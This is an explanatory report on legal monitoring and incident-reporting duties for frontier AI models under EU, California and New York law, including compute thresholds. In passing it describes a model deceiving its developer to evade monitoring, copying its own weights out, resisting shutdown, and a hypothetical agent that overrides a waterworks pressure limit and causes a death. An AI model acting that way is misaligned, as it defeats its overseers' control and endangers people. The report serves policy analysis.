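# Systemic-risk monitoring duties for frontier AI: now, or only when models become more powerful

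## Systemic risk, monitoring duties and the question of timing

A systemic-risk monitoring duty legally requires the developer of a highly capable AI model to keep collecting and assessing evidence about the large-scale harm the model could cause, and to report serious incidents to a public authority. The European Union, California and New York already require such developers to report incidents, and a federal bill is before the US Congress. Legislators disagree about which models the duty should cover and when it should start. Some want it to apply to models already on the market. Others would wait until developers build more powerful models, or would regulate how people use AI instead of the models themselves.

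Much of the disagreement depends on definitions. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review of the field's vocabulary, notes that writers often use "foundation model", "generative AI" and "frontier AI" interchangeably, although a statutory definition determines whom a law binds. One of its examples is the US export controls of the 1990s, which defined a "high-performance computer" by a fixed processing speed. Officials had to revise the figure six times within a decade because computers kept getting faster.

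### Models and providers

A foundation model is an AI model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT are familiar examples. Under SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, a foundation model must be trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks, according to the statutory text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). EU law uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for much the same thing. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the official text of the AI Act's definitions, excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

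"Frontier model" is a relative term. In *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) applies it to the most advanced models at a given time, and in May 2026 he counted seven, from seven companies. Because the models that qualify change with each release, the term is awkward to write into law, so legislators usually use training compute instead. This is the total number of arithmetic steps used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. A model that crossed the threshold in 2025 therefore remains a frontier model under California law even after newer models have overtaken it.

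The AI Act defines a provider as a company or other body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name, even if the model is free. California's SB 53 uses the term "frontier developer", which includes anyone who has begun to train a frontier model, so a company can come under the statute months before it has a model to sell. SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for developers with annual revenues above $500 million.

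### Systemic risk and catastrophic risk

The phrase "systemic risk" comes from finance. Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, trace it through the study of bank runs, in which the failure of a few local banks spread across a whole system, and through the European rules that followed the 2008 crisis. In that tradition, the danger comes more from the connections between institutions than from any one institution.

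Article 3(65) of the AI Act borrows the phrase and gives it a different build. It has four parts:

- The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". Article 3(64) explains high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed what the most advanced models have shown. A danger that any small model poses equally well would seem to fall outside.
- It must have "a significant impact on the Union market".
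- That impact must come either from the models' reach, meaning roughly how widely people and businesses use them, or from negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The effects may be actual or "reasonably foreseeable", so a provider cannot wait for harm to occur before treating a risk as systemic.
- It must be one that can spread "at scale across the value chain", the chain that runs from the model's provider through the companies that build products on it to the people who use them.

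The first condition has drawn the most criticism. Hacker and colleagues doubt that large-scale discrimination or a steady output of false statements is specific to the most advanced models, and conclude that the definition may miss both. Recital 110 in the Act's preamble suggests that the definition covers them. The recital, reproduced in *Chapter V*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's annotated copy of the rules on models, lists harmful bias, discrimination and disinformation as examples of systemic risk, along with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. Recitals guide interpretation but are not binding on their own, so the question remains open.

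California's counterpart, catastrophic risk, is much narrower. SB 53 covers only a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also arise in one of three ways: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or conduct that would be a serious crime if a human did it; or evades the control of its developer or user. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts this focus with more immediate risks such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy, which SB 53 does not address.

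### Monitoring, testing and restriction

Public argument about "regulating frontier AI" tends to run together three kinds of rule that make different demands on a provider.

Monitoring concerns what happens after a model is built, especially once people use it. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to track, document and report serious incidents. The Act defines serious incidents for AI systems, the products that companies build on models. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. California's legislature also linked reporting to monitoring, finding that incident reports "enable monitoring of the post-deployment impacts of artificial intelligence".

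Evaluators test a model under conditions they choose. Article 55 lists testing as a separate obligation and includes adversarial testing, in which evaluators try to make the model do harm. Recital 114 calls for this work "in particular" before the model first reaches the market.

Restriction prevents or limits the release or use of a model. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) surveys several bills in Congress that contain such rules. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the technical means to shut down their systems. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would bar the release of superintelligent AI, and would pause advanced AI development until Congress sets up an agency to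 protect the public.

The case for acting early differs for monitoring, testing and restriction. A monitoring duty takes staff time and requires some disclosure, but the provider can go on selling the model, and records of how people used this year's model will exist only if someone keeps them this year. Recital 111 of the AI Act acknowledges that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better after release. The case for mandatory testing depends largely on whether good tests exist, because a bad test delays a product and reveals little. Mistakes about restriction do the most damage, since a mistaken ban withholds a useful product from everybody and a late one may not be able to undo the harm. A person can consistently want monitoring today and oppose any restriction until the evidence is stronger. Because the FRONTIER Act combines incident reports and independent audits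 with the emergency power, a legislator's vote on the whole bill would reveal little about their view of any one part.

### Four ways of deferring a duty

A legislature can enact a monitoring duty that does not cover today's models or that has no force for a time. It can do this in four ways, and one statute can combine several.

A legislature can delay a monitoring duty by setting its compute threshold above existing models. The duty then takes effect without a further vote once a developer completes a large enough training run, and it can bind a whole industry a few years later. The length of the delay depends on the threshold. Sexton, using counts by the research group Epoch AI, reports that at least 30 models had passed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by June 2025, but only a handful had passed the 10^26 threshold used by California and New York. The projection for 2030 is 239 models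 above the higher threshold.

A definition can also refer to abilities that today's models lack. The criteria in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act include the ability to speed up AI research, to enter secured systems without authorisation, and to keep running when a human tries to shut the system down. Drafters who use such a definition don't have to guess how much compute will produce a dangerous model, but someone has to test for the abilities, and today's models may be closer to meeting the definition than the drafters suppose. Given the breaches by AI agents that Crowell & Moring mention, some existing systems may already meet the criterion on unauthorised entry. A definition based on capability also doesn't always delay regulation. The AI Act measures high-impact capabilities against the best models of the day, so some model always qualifies.

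A late start date delays a duty until a set time, whatever models exist by then. A California Assembly committee analysis of an earlier version of SB 53 describes yearly third-party audits that would have begun only in 2030, to give a young auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law has no audit requirement, but large developers must describe how they use outside assessors. The EU gave models already on the market two years longer to comply than new ones.

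The remaining device is a late enforcement date. The chapter on general-purpose models applies from 2 August 2025, "with the exception of Article 101", the article on fines (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*). According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, enforcement through fines begins on 2 August 2026. In the year between, providers of new models had a legal duty but faced no fine from the Commission for neglecting it.

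Legislators can also regulate the strongest models first and leave weaker ones for later. California's legislature did this, finding that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and might then need separate legislation.

### How the question arose

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI by use. It would have banned a few uses and put strict rules on high-risk ones, which the Commission expected to make up 5 to 15 percent of applications. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* recounts that the supplier of a pre-trained model only had to cooperate with the companies that built on it. The Council, which represents the member states, largely kept this approach in the position it adopted on 6 December 2022, days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Under that position, a model's provider could escape the rules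 by excluding high-risk uses in its terms.

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 with a "system card", a document on the model's behaviour and dangers. The card listed risks including disinformation, the spread of weapons, cybersecurity, privacy and bias. One model could give rise to all of them, in products its provider had never seen, and a law organised by use had no obvious category for such a model. The European Parliament responded in June with duties for foundation models themselves. A much-cited paper of July 2023 proposed a compute threshold for dangerous capabilities. Negotiators for Parliament and Council then argued over figures from 10^21 to 10^26 FLOP before settling on 10^25 in the political agreement of 8 December.

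Four positions emerged from that year, and the later debate still moves among them:

- *Duties for all foundation models now.* Parliament's text of June 2023 would have required providers to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, rights, the environment and democracy, whatever the size of the model.
- *Duties for the largest present models now.* The EU's negotiators chose this in December 2023, with light documentation duties for the rest, and California's legislature followed in 2025 with a higher line and no duties below it.
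- *Duties only for more capable future models.* The July 2023 paper comes nearest, with its example of 10^26 FLOP, a line well above the scale of GPT-4. Its authors offered the figure as a simple sign of possible danger, which is not the same as arguing for delay.
- *No duty at the level of the model, and rules on uses instead.* The Commission held this view in 2021, and the Council mostly did in 2022. The US Take It Down Act is a law of this type: it punishes people who distribute intimate images without consent and puts no safety duty on the model that made them. Sexton, who cites it with approval, wants rules for frontier models as well.

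A government's opposition to a particular bill does not always show where it stands on timing. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill on safety plans and incident reports for models above 10^26 operations. A month later the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", so it may have objected at least partly to states writing the rules.

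### Why the question is still open

The American side of the dispute became more urgent with the midterm elections of November 2026, which gave Democrats majorities in both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. That summer, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers only developers who train models above 10^26 operations. In its original form, the Act would also have stopped states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan's outline of 19 November would let stricter state laws stand. Her new version would also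 add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of the month.

A separate proposal would bar states from making AI rules for three years. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI" at a debate that Keith (2026) covered in December in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. He plans to reintroduce the bill in the coming session. California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, on whether the state's definition of a frontier model still fits the models at the frontier.

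## What a monitoring duty requires, step by step

A monitoring duty runs from gathering evidence to correcting the problem, and each step depends on the one before. A company cannot report an injury it never hears about, and an authority can do little with a report if nobody has traced the injury to a cause. The EU's rules set out nearly every step, while California's deal mostly with reporting.

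### What providers can see

Tests before release cannot fully predict a model's effects, which depend on how people use the model and which tools they connect to it. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) therefore argue in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* that governments should gather evidence after release. They sort that evidence into three kinds, which different companies tend to hold.

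Integration and usage data show how heavily people use a model, in which industries and regions, and through which products. A government could learn from them that a critical sector had come to rely on a single model. The model's host, the company whose servers run it, usually has these figures. The host is often the provider, as with OpenAI's models, but Microsoft hosted Mistral Large, a model from the French company Mistral, on its Azure cloud service.

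Application data show what people do with a particular product. They include the purpose of a request, such as screening CVs or seeking therapy, and the tools the product lets the model use, such as a web browser. The company that makes the product holds this information. Duolingo, for example, receives usage data from Duolingo Max, a language-learning product that uses GPT-4. The host processes the same requests, but its customers expect confidentiality, so it may analyse them only in anonymised form.

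Impact and incident data cover the consequences, from accidents and near misses to slow changes in employment. Nobody in the supply chain automatically has this data. If a recruiter uses a chatbot to rank applicants, the provider may see the request, but only the recruiter knows who got an interview. EU law calls the recruiter a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system in its work. Evidence about a whole labour market would have to come from surveys or official statistics.

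How much a provider can see depends on how it releases the model. OpenAI is the developer, host and application provider for ChatGPT, so it can see a whole conversation, though not what the user does afterwards. It sees less when another company builds the product on its model, and a provider that lets people download a model may see almost nothing.

Stein and colleagues place the most emphasis on connecting the three kinds of data, for instance by matching an incident to logs of what the model was doing at the time. Their evidence that this helps is mixed and comes from other industries. The US Food and Drug Administration links doctors' observations to data on whole populations, and can then add a warning label or withdraw a drug. Transport accident investigators have helped cut deaths sharply, but only in high-income countries.

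### What EU providers must collect

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to test their models, report incidents, assess and reduce systemic risks, and protect the models against theft and attack. The article does not list monitoring methods or set a deadline in days, and says only "without undue delay". It also does not use the term "post-market monitoring", which appears in recital 114 in Hannes Snellman's annotated copy of the Act as one example of how a provider might keep assessing risk.

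The detail comes from the Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Providers that sign can rely on the Code to show that they comply with Article 55, while the others must satisfy the Commission that their own methods are adequate. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these obligations, according to their statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of the text from the non-profit Future of Life Institute.

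Signatories must monitor a model from the day it reaches the market until they withdraw it from sale. Measure 3.5 of the Code lists eleven examples of how to do this. They include:

- collecting feedback from users and offering anonymous reporting channels;
- paying people who find faults;
- searching public forums, software repositories and known malware for signs of how people use the model;
- keeping logs in a form that protects users' privacy;
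- recording breaches of the model's terms of use and any incidents that follow.

A signatory must take the examples into account but need not adopt any particular one. However, if it builds its model into a chatbot or another system of its own, it must monitor the model there. In Stein and colleagues' terms, a provider must use the application data it already holds, and it has more freedom in how it learns about products that other companies run.

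Outside evaluators are another source of evidence. Signatories must normally give an adequate number of them free access to the model's most capable version on the market, to its chain of thought (the intermediate reasoning that some models write out) and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and usually cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days. The access requirement does not apply if the model counts as no riskier than one that has already passed a full assessment, or than one released before the Code.

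Under Measure 9.1, signatories must also look for incidents outside their own data, in police and press reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They must tell users and downstream companies about any channel for reporting incidents directly.

The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises all of this. At a meeting with signatories on 17 July 2026, it presented ways to support risk assessment with data on real-world use, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*.

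### Who assesses the evidence

The provider judges its own evidence. Under the Code, signatories set "systemic risk tiers", which are measurable levels of capability, and explain which levels they consider acceptable and why. At least one tier must be above the model's current capabilities. Signatories must also leave a safety margin for errors, such as tests that failed to reveal everything the model can do.

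This assessment must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. Signatories must also list other possible systemic risks, and the Code's examples include threats to privacy and non-discrimination. A provider therefore has to consider discrimination but may conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of it, so the dispute that Hacker and colleagues raised over the Act's definition can still arise.

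Measure 8.1 divides a company's responsibility for risk into four jobs. A board committee oversees the work. The executives who run research or products manage the risks those activities create. A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors their work, and must not also run research or products. Auditors check whether the arrangements work. Companies may choose another structure, but a company that uses this one is presumed to comply with the measure, to the extent that the structure suits the model's risks. Small companies can use a simpler version.

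The European Commission's report *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) focuses on this measure because it found this measure most in need of clarification. The report interprets the commitment on responsibility without amending it, and the three measures it describes are those in the July 2025 text.

If the two executive jobs are separate, someone whose targets do not depend on a product's success also looks at the warning signs. But both executives still work for the provider, and an employee who thinks they are wrong may have to go outside the company. The Code's chairs considered existing legal protection for whistleblowers too limited and recommended that the AI Office set up a dedicated channel for disclosures about AI.

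### When EU providers must report

Signatories send the AI Office two kinds of report, with different triggers.

A Model Report describes the model, the provider's assessment of its risks and the reasons for considering them acceptable. The provider must submit it by the time the model reaches the market, but may get another 15 business days if it supplies an interim version. The provider must update the report when new evidence materially undermines those reasons. A change in how people use the model can be enough, and so can a near miss, which the Code defines as a serious incident that could have happened but did not. For its most capable models, a signatory must normally send an update at least every six months, even if nothing has gone wrong.

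An incident report concerns harm that has already occurred. Measure 9.3 sets the deadline for the first report by the type of harm:

- 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or the copying of them out of secure storage by the model itself;
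- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to physical or mental health, to property or to the environment, or for a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights.

The Code is more specific than the Act here, because the Act's definition of a serious incident has no separate category for cybersecurity breaches. The Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code uses "days" in this list and "business days" elsewhere, which suggests that weekends count. It also allows later reports in "exceptional circumstances", which it does not define.

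The deadline runs from when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved, which may be well after the event. A provider that investigates quickly may therefore have an earlier deadline than one that avoids investigating, although the duty to search outside sources makes it harder to stay unaware for long. The duty applies even without proof if the provider suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that the model led to the harm, and an indirect link is enough.

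The first report covers the dates of the incident, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model and its involvement, the response so far, and any action the provider recommends to the authorities. The provider updates the report at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and files a final version within 60 days of the resolution. The final version adds an analysis of the root cause, including the inputs, the outputs and any safeguards that failed. Signatories keep the records for at least five years.

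All these reports go to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. In November 2025 the Commission issued a form for them (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*). Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

Companies that build high-risk AI systems have a separate reporting duty under Article 73 of the Act, and the European Commission has drafted guidance and a form for that duty. So one accident can lead to two reports, one from the maker of the model and one from the maker of the product.

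### What must happen after a report

A signatory can call an incident resolved only once it has taken corrective measures to repair the harm where possible and reduce the risk of a repeat. The measures depend on its own assessment. If the risk is no longer acceptable, or soon will not be, Measure 4.2 requires the signatory to act before it goes on developing, selling or using the model. It might train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, or allow access only to approved customers. Where necessary, it must restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It then repeats the assessment.

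At this step, monitoring can lead to restriction, because a signatory that finds an unacceptable risk has promised to stop until it has dealt with the problem. The signatory still decides for itself whether a risk is unacceptable, using criteria it wrote.

To check a provider's monitoring, the AI Office can demand documents and, if these are insufficient, run its own tests on a model, as Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. In one set of its first formal requests, the Office asked how providers monitor models already on the market. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August 2026, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August.

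### What California and New York require

SB 53 has no equivalent of the Code's list of monitoring methods. Large frontier developers must instead publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to describe how the company identifies and responds to "critical safety incidents", and the company largely decides how to do that. Every frontier developer, large or small, must then report such incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. The statute recognises four kinds:

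- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk, in the statute's narrow sense, comes about and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A frontier model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, and does so in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Behaviour that a test was designed to provoke does not count.

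The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it. If it finds an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours. It may amend its report later but does not have to, whereas an EU signatory must provide regular updates and a final analysis. SB 53 also has no rule like Measure 4.2 on withdrawing a model. The main pressure to correct a fault comes from the company's own framework, because a large developer that departs from it faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

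New York's RAISE Act shortens the reporting period to 72 hours. A company operating in both states will in practice have to meet the New York deadline for any incident both laws cover.

The California and EU rules diverge most over the events that lead to a report:

| What happens | First report under the EU Code | First report under California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure suffers serious, irreversible disruption | 2 days | 15 days, if the harm reaches the catastrophic-risk line or loss of control injures someone |
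| Someone steals a model's weights | 5 days, if the breach is serious | 15 days, if death or bodily injury results |
| One person dies | 10 days | 15 days, if loss of control or interference with the weights caused the death |
| A model leads to unlawful discrimination | 15 days, if it breaches EU law protecting fundamental rights | No report |
| A model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, and no harm follows | No incident report, though the provider may have to update its Model Report | 15 days, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk |

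The European duty is wider and quicker than California's on nearly every row. The exception is the last row, where California's legislature treated a model hiding its behaviour from its developer as a warning the state should hear about, even if no one was injured. Under the Code, such deception would usually count as a near miss at most.

California and the EU also differ on models that a company uses only internally. Large developers in California must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, and must state in every incident report whether internal use was involved. EU post-market monitoring begins only when a model reaches the market. However, the Code's commitment on serious incidents covers the "entire model lifecycle", and the European Commission's *Recital 115* refers to incidents that arise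 from a model's "development or use". A provider that plans to sell a model may therefore have to report an accident during development. It is less clear whether this applies to a model the provider never intends to sell, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used only for research, development or prototyping before release.

### One incident under both sets of rules

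Suppose a provider sells access to a frontier model in Europe and the United States, has signed the Code, and counts as a large frontier developer in California. A software firm uses the model to build an agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, and sells it to a European city's waterworks. On 1 March the agent overrides a pressure limit and damages the main pumps beyond repair. A hospital loses its water supply, and a patient dies on 3 March. On 5 March the software firm tells the provider that the model issued the commands.

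The provider must report the damage to the waterworks to the AI Office by 7 March. It has until 15 March to report the death, but would probably report both together. The relevant national authority receives the report too, where applicable. If the provider files on 7 March and the investigation continues, its next update is due by 4 April. If it resolves the incident on 30 April, the final report is due by 29 June.

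Meanwhile, the provider has to reconsider whether the model's risks are acceptable and update its Model Report. It might bar customers from connecting the model to industrial equipment until it has a fix. If the agent counts as a high-risk system, the software firm must make its own report under Article 73 once that duty applies.

If the same thing happened at a waterworks in Sacramento, the provider would first have to work out whether it was a critical safety incident. One death and the cost of the pumps are far below the catastrophic-risk thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Nobody interfered with the model's weights, so the incident would qualify only if the provider lost control of the model and a death resulted. SB 53 does not define loss of control, and lawyers could argue about whether an agent that ignores a pressure limit has escaped its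 developer's control or just made a bad mistake.

If the episode was a loss of control, the provider must report it to the Office of Emergency Services by 20 March. If the provider also discovers on 5 March that other waterworks run the same agent and that lives are in imminent danger, it must warn an appropriate authority by 6 March. If the episode was only a mistake, SB 53 requires no report, although the provider may still make one.

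If nobody had been hurt, the European deadline of 7 March would still apply because of the pumps. In California, the provider would have to report the incident only if the model had also deceived the provider or the damage had exceeded $1 billion.

### The limits of monitoring

The waterworks case is easy because the damage was visible and the software firm told the provider what had happened. Many harms are harder to detect. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reviews the unsolved problems at each stage from planning to mitigation, but leaves out monitoring and reporting to keep its scope manageable. It warns readers not to take a short list of problems in an area as a sign of maturity, since people may not understand the area well enough to state its problems.

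They found that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature, and that most organisations do not systematically list possible misuses of their systems. A provider is unlikely to have designed its logs to reveal a misuse it has not thought of.

Privacy limits what a provider may look at, even when it has access to all the data. People put personal details into chatbots and expect them to stay private. Stein and colleagues suggest that users could consent to donate their conversations, or that the provider could analyse the data in anonymised form. But people who volunteer their conversations may differ from those who misuse a model, and an analyst who sees only totals may miss the single conversation that led to a death. Business customers add another obstacle, because figures on who uses a model, where and for what could help their competitors or the provider's.

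Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are harder to monitor. Some monitoring remains possible when people run such a model on a large cloud service, because the cloud company hosts the model and processes the usage data. But anyone with suitable hardware can run the model privately. Stein and colleagues conclude that collecting data at scale from these small, scattered hosts would be difficult.

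The EU AI Act's exemptions for open-source models do not cover those with systemic risk, so the provider of such a model owes the same incident reports as OpenAI does for ChatGPT. To learn of incidents, it has to rely on public forums, the press and whatever users choose to tell it. Recital 112 of the Act says that early notice of such a model is especially important because compliance measures may be harder to implement after an open-source release. The strongest corrective measure in the Code is of little use once an open-weight model has been released, because the provider cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

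Even with full logs, a provider may struggle to show that its model caused a harm, because the software around the model, the customer's instructions and the user's decisions also contribute to the outcome. Partly for this reason, the Code lowers the standard of proof to reasonable suspicion. According to its preamble, signatories must keep records before anything has gone wrong because the relevant information may have been "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a provider learns of an incident.

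Incident reports are also poorly suited to gradual harm. They require start and end dates, a victim or affected group, and a chain of events, which works for a burst pump or a stolen file. Suppose hundreds of employers use the same model to screen CVs, and it ranks applicants with foreign names slightly lower. Each employer sees only a few doubtful decisions, and the pattern appears only when someone combines the host's usage data with outcomes from many employers. No single company has both sets of data, and neither Article 55 nor SB 53 requires anyone to combine them. Stein and colleagues want governments to do this, which would require staff, money and the legal power to ask for the data.

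## How compute thresholds decide which models are covered

A compute threshold set above every existing model delays a duty for an unknown time, because nobody knows for certain when a developer will train a model that crosses it. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set its reporting threshold at 10^26 operations. In *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an article for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Maldonado notes that no model on the market had crossed that threshold at the time.

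California's SB 1047, a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, also used the 10^26 threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) write in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that most of the bill's supporters defended the figure as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4, and that no finding in the research literature tied it to catastrophic risk.

### Estimating training compute

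Developers usually estimate training compute with a short formula:

C ≈ 6ND

Training compute is estimated as C ≈ 6ND, where C is measured in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the number of tokens (pieces of text) the model processes in training. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust each parameter takes about four more, for a total of six. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, calls this the standard approximation.

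Suppose a developer trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24

A model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens needs about six times as much:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

These are roughly the dimensions of two of Meta's Llama 3 models, and Meta's paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives the same training compute of 3.8 × 10^25 for the larger one. The table compares both models with the EU threshold, the threshold in California and New York, and the lower threshold of 10^24 that Hacker has proposed.

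| Model | Training compute | 10^24 | 10^25 (EU) | 10^26 (California, New York) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10^24 | Above | Below | Below |
| 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens | 3.8 × 10^25 | Above | Above | Below |

A smaller model can also cross a compute threshold if its developer trains it on more tokens. The 70-billion-parameter model would pass 10^25 floating-point operations at about 24 trillion tokens, and *UberWeb* lists several Qwen3 models trained on 36 trillion. The 405-billion-parameter model would need about 41 trillion tokens to pass 10^26.

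A developer chooses N and D before training starts, so it can tell in advance which laws will apply. EU law relies on this when it requires providers to notify the Commission within two weeks of the date a model meets the 10^25 threshold or they expect it to, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* explains.

The formula needs an adjustment for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token. *UberWeb* counts only those active parameters. By that count, a model that uses 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters on each token and trains on 15 trillion tokens has a training compute of 3.6 × 10^24, well below the EU's threshold. Counting all its parameters would give ten times as much and put the model above the threshold.

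A developer can also estimate training compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran and the speed they achieved. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* includes examples of both methods from the Commission's 2025 guidelines. A model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, the same result as 6ND. Another has only 1 billion parameters but used 370,000 hours on H100 chips, and it comes to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

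Compute is harder for outsiders to estimate, because many companies publish neither set of figures. In those cases, Epoch AI estimates compute from a model's scores on standard tests. When it tried this on models whose true compute it knew, its estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated 2.0 × 10^25 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model instead of 6.3 × 10^24, which wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold. It made the same mistake with Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B. A regulator that suspects a provider of not reporting a model near the threshold would therefore need the provider's own records to check.

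### When models crossed each line

Training GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, about a third of 10^24. By 2022, Google had trained its largest PaLM model with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, according to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). The same paper lists DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla at a little over half of 10^24.

Epoch estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, was trained with about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. When the EU's negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10^25 that December, at least one model on sale was already above it. *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act*, by Bommasani, Hau and colleagues, listed eight such models from seven developers as of August 2024. Epoch's list had grown to 33 by mid-2025, with 22 more that it could not rule out. Part of the increase came from better estimates. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, for example,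 but it appears only on the later list.

The number of companies grew more slowly than the number of models. Epoch's 33 models came from 12 developers. This matters to regulators because one company can use the same staff, logs and reporting procedures for several models.

The first model above 10^26 was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). It came out sixteen months after the executive order set that threshold and one month after President Trump revoked the order.

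Could anyone have predicted that delay? If training runs grow at a steady rate, the time until one reaches a threshold is roughly

t ≈ ln(T/F) / ln(g)

where T is the threshold, F the largest run so far and g the factor by which the largest run grows each year. Epoch AI puts g at about 5 since 2020. With T at 10^26 and F at GPT-4's 2.1 × 10^25, t comes to just under a year, so a model should have crossed the line in spring 2024. An earlier Epoch report, Epoch AI's *Tracking large scale AI models*, also expected the crossing in 2024. The real gap after GPT-4 was almost two years. A legislator who relied on the trend would have delayed the duty for about twice as long as intended, whereas a start date in the statute would have left no doubt.

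Epoch's projections for the 10^26 line vary widely with what it assumes about investment:

| Scenario | Largest computing cluster in 2030 | Models above 10^26 by 2027 | Models above 10^26 by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | About $1 trillion | About 80 | 528 |

Even in the conservative scenario, a threshold that covered no models in 2023 would cover dozens by 2030. Epoch concludes that regulators will have to either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold.

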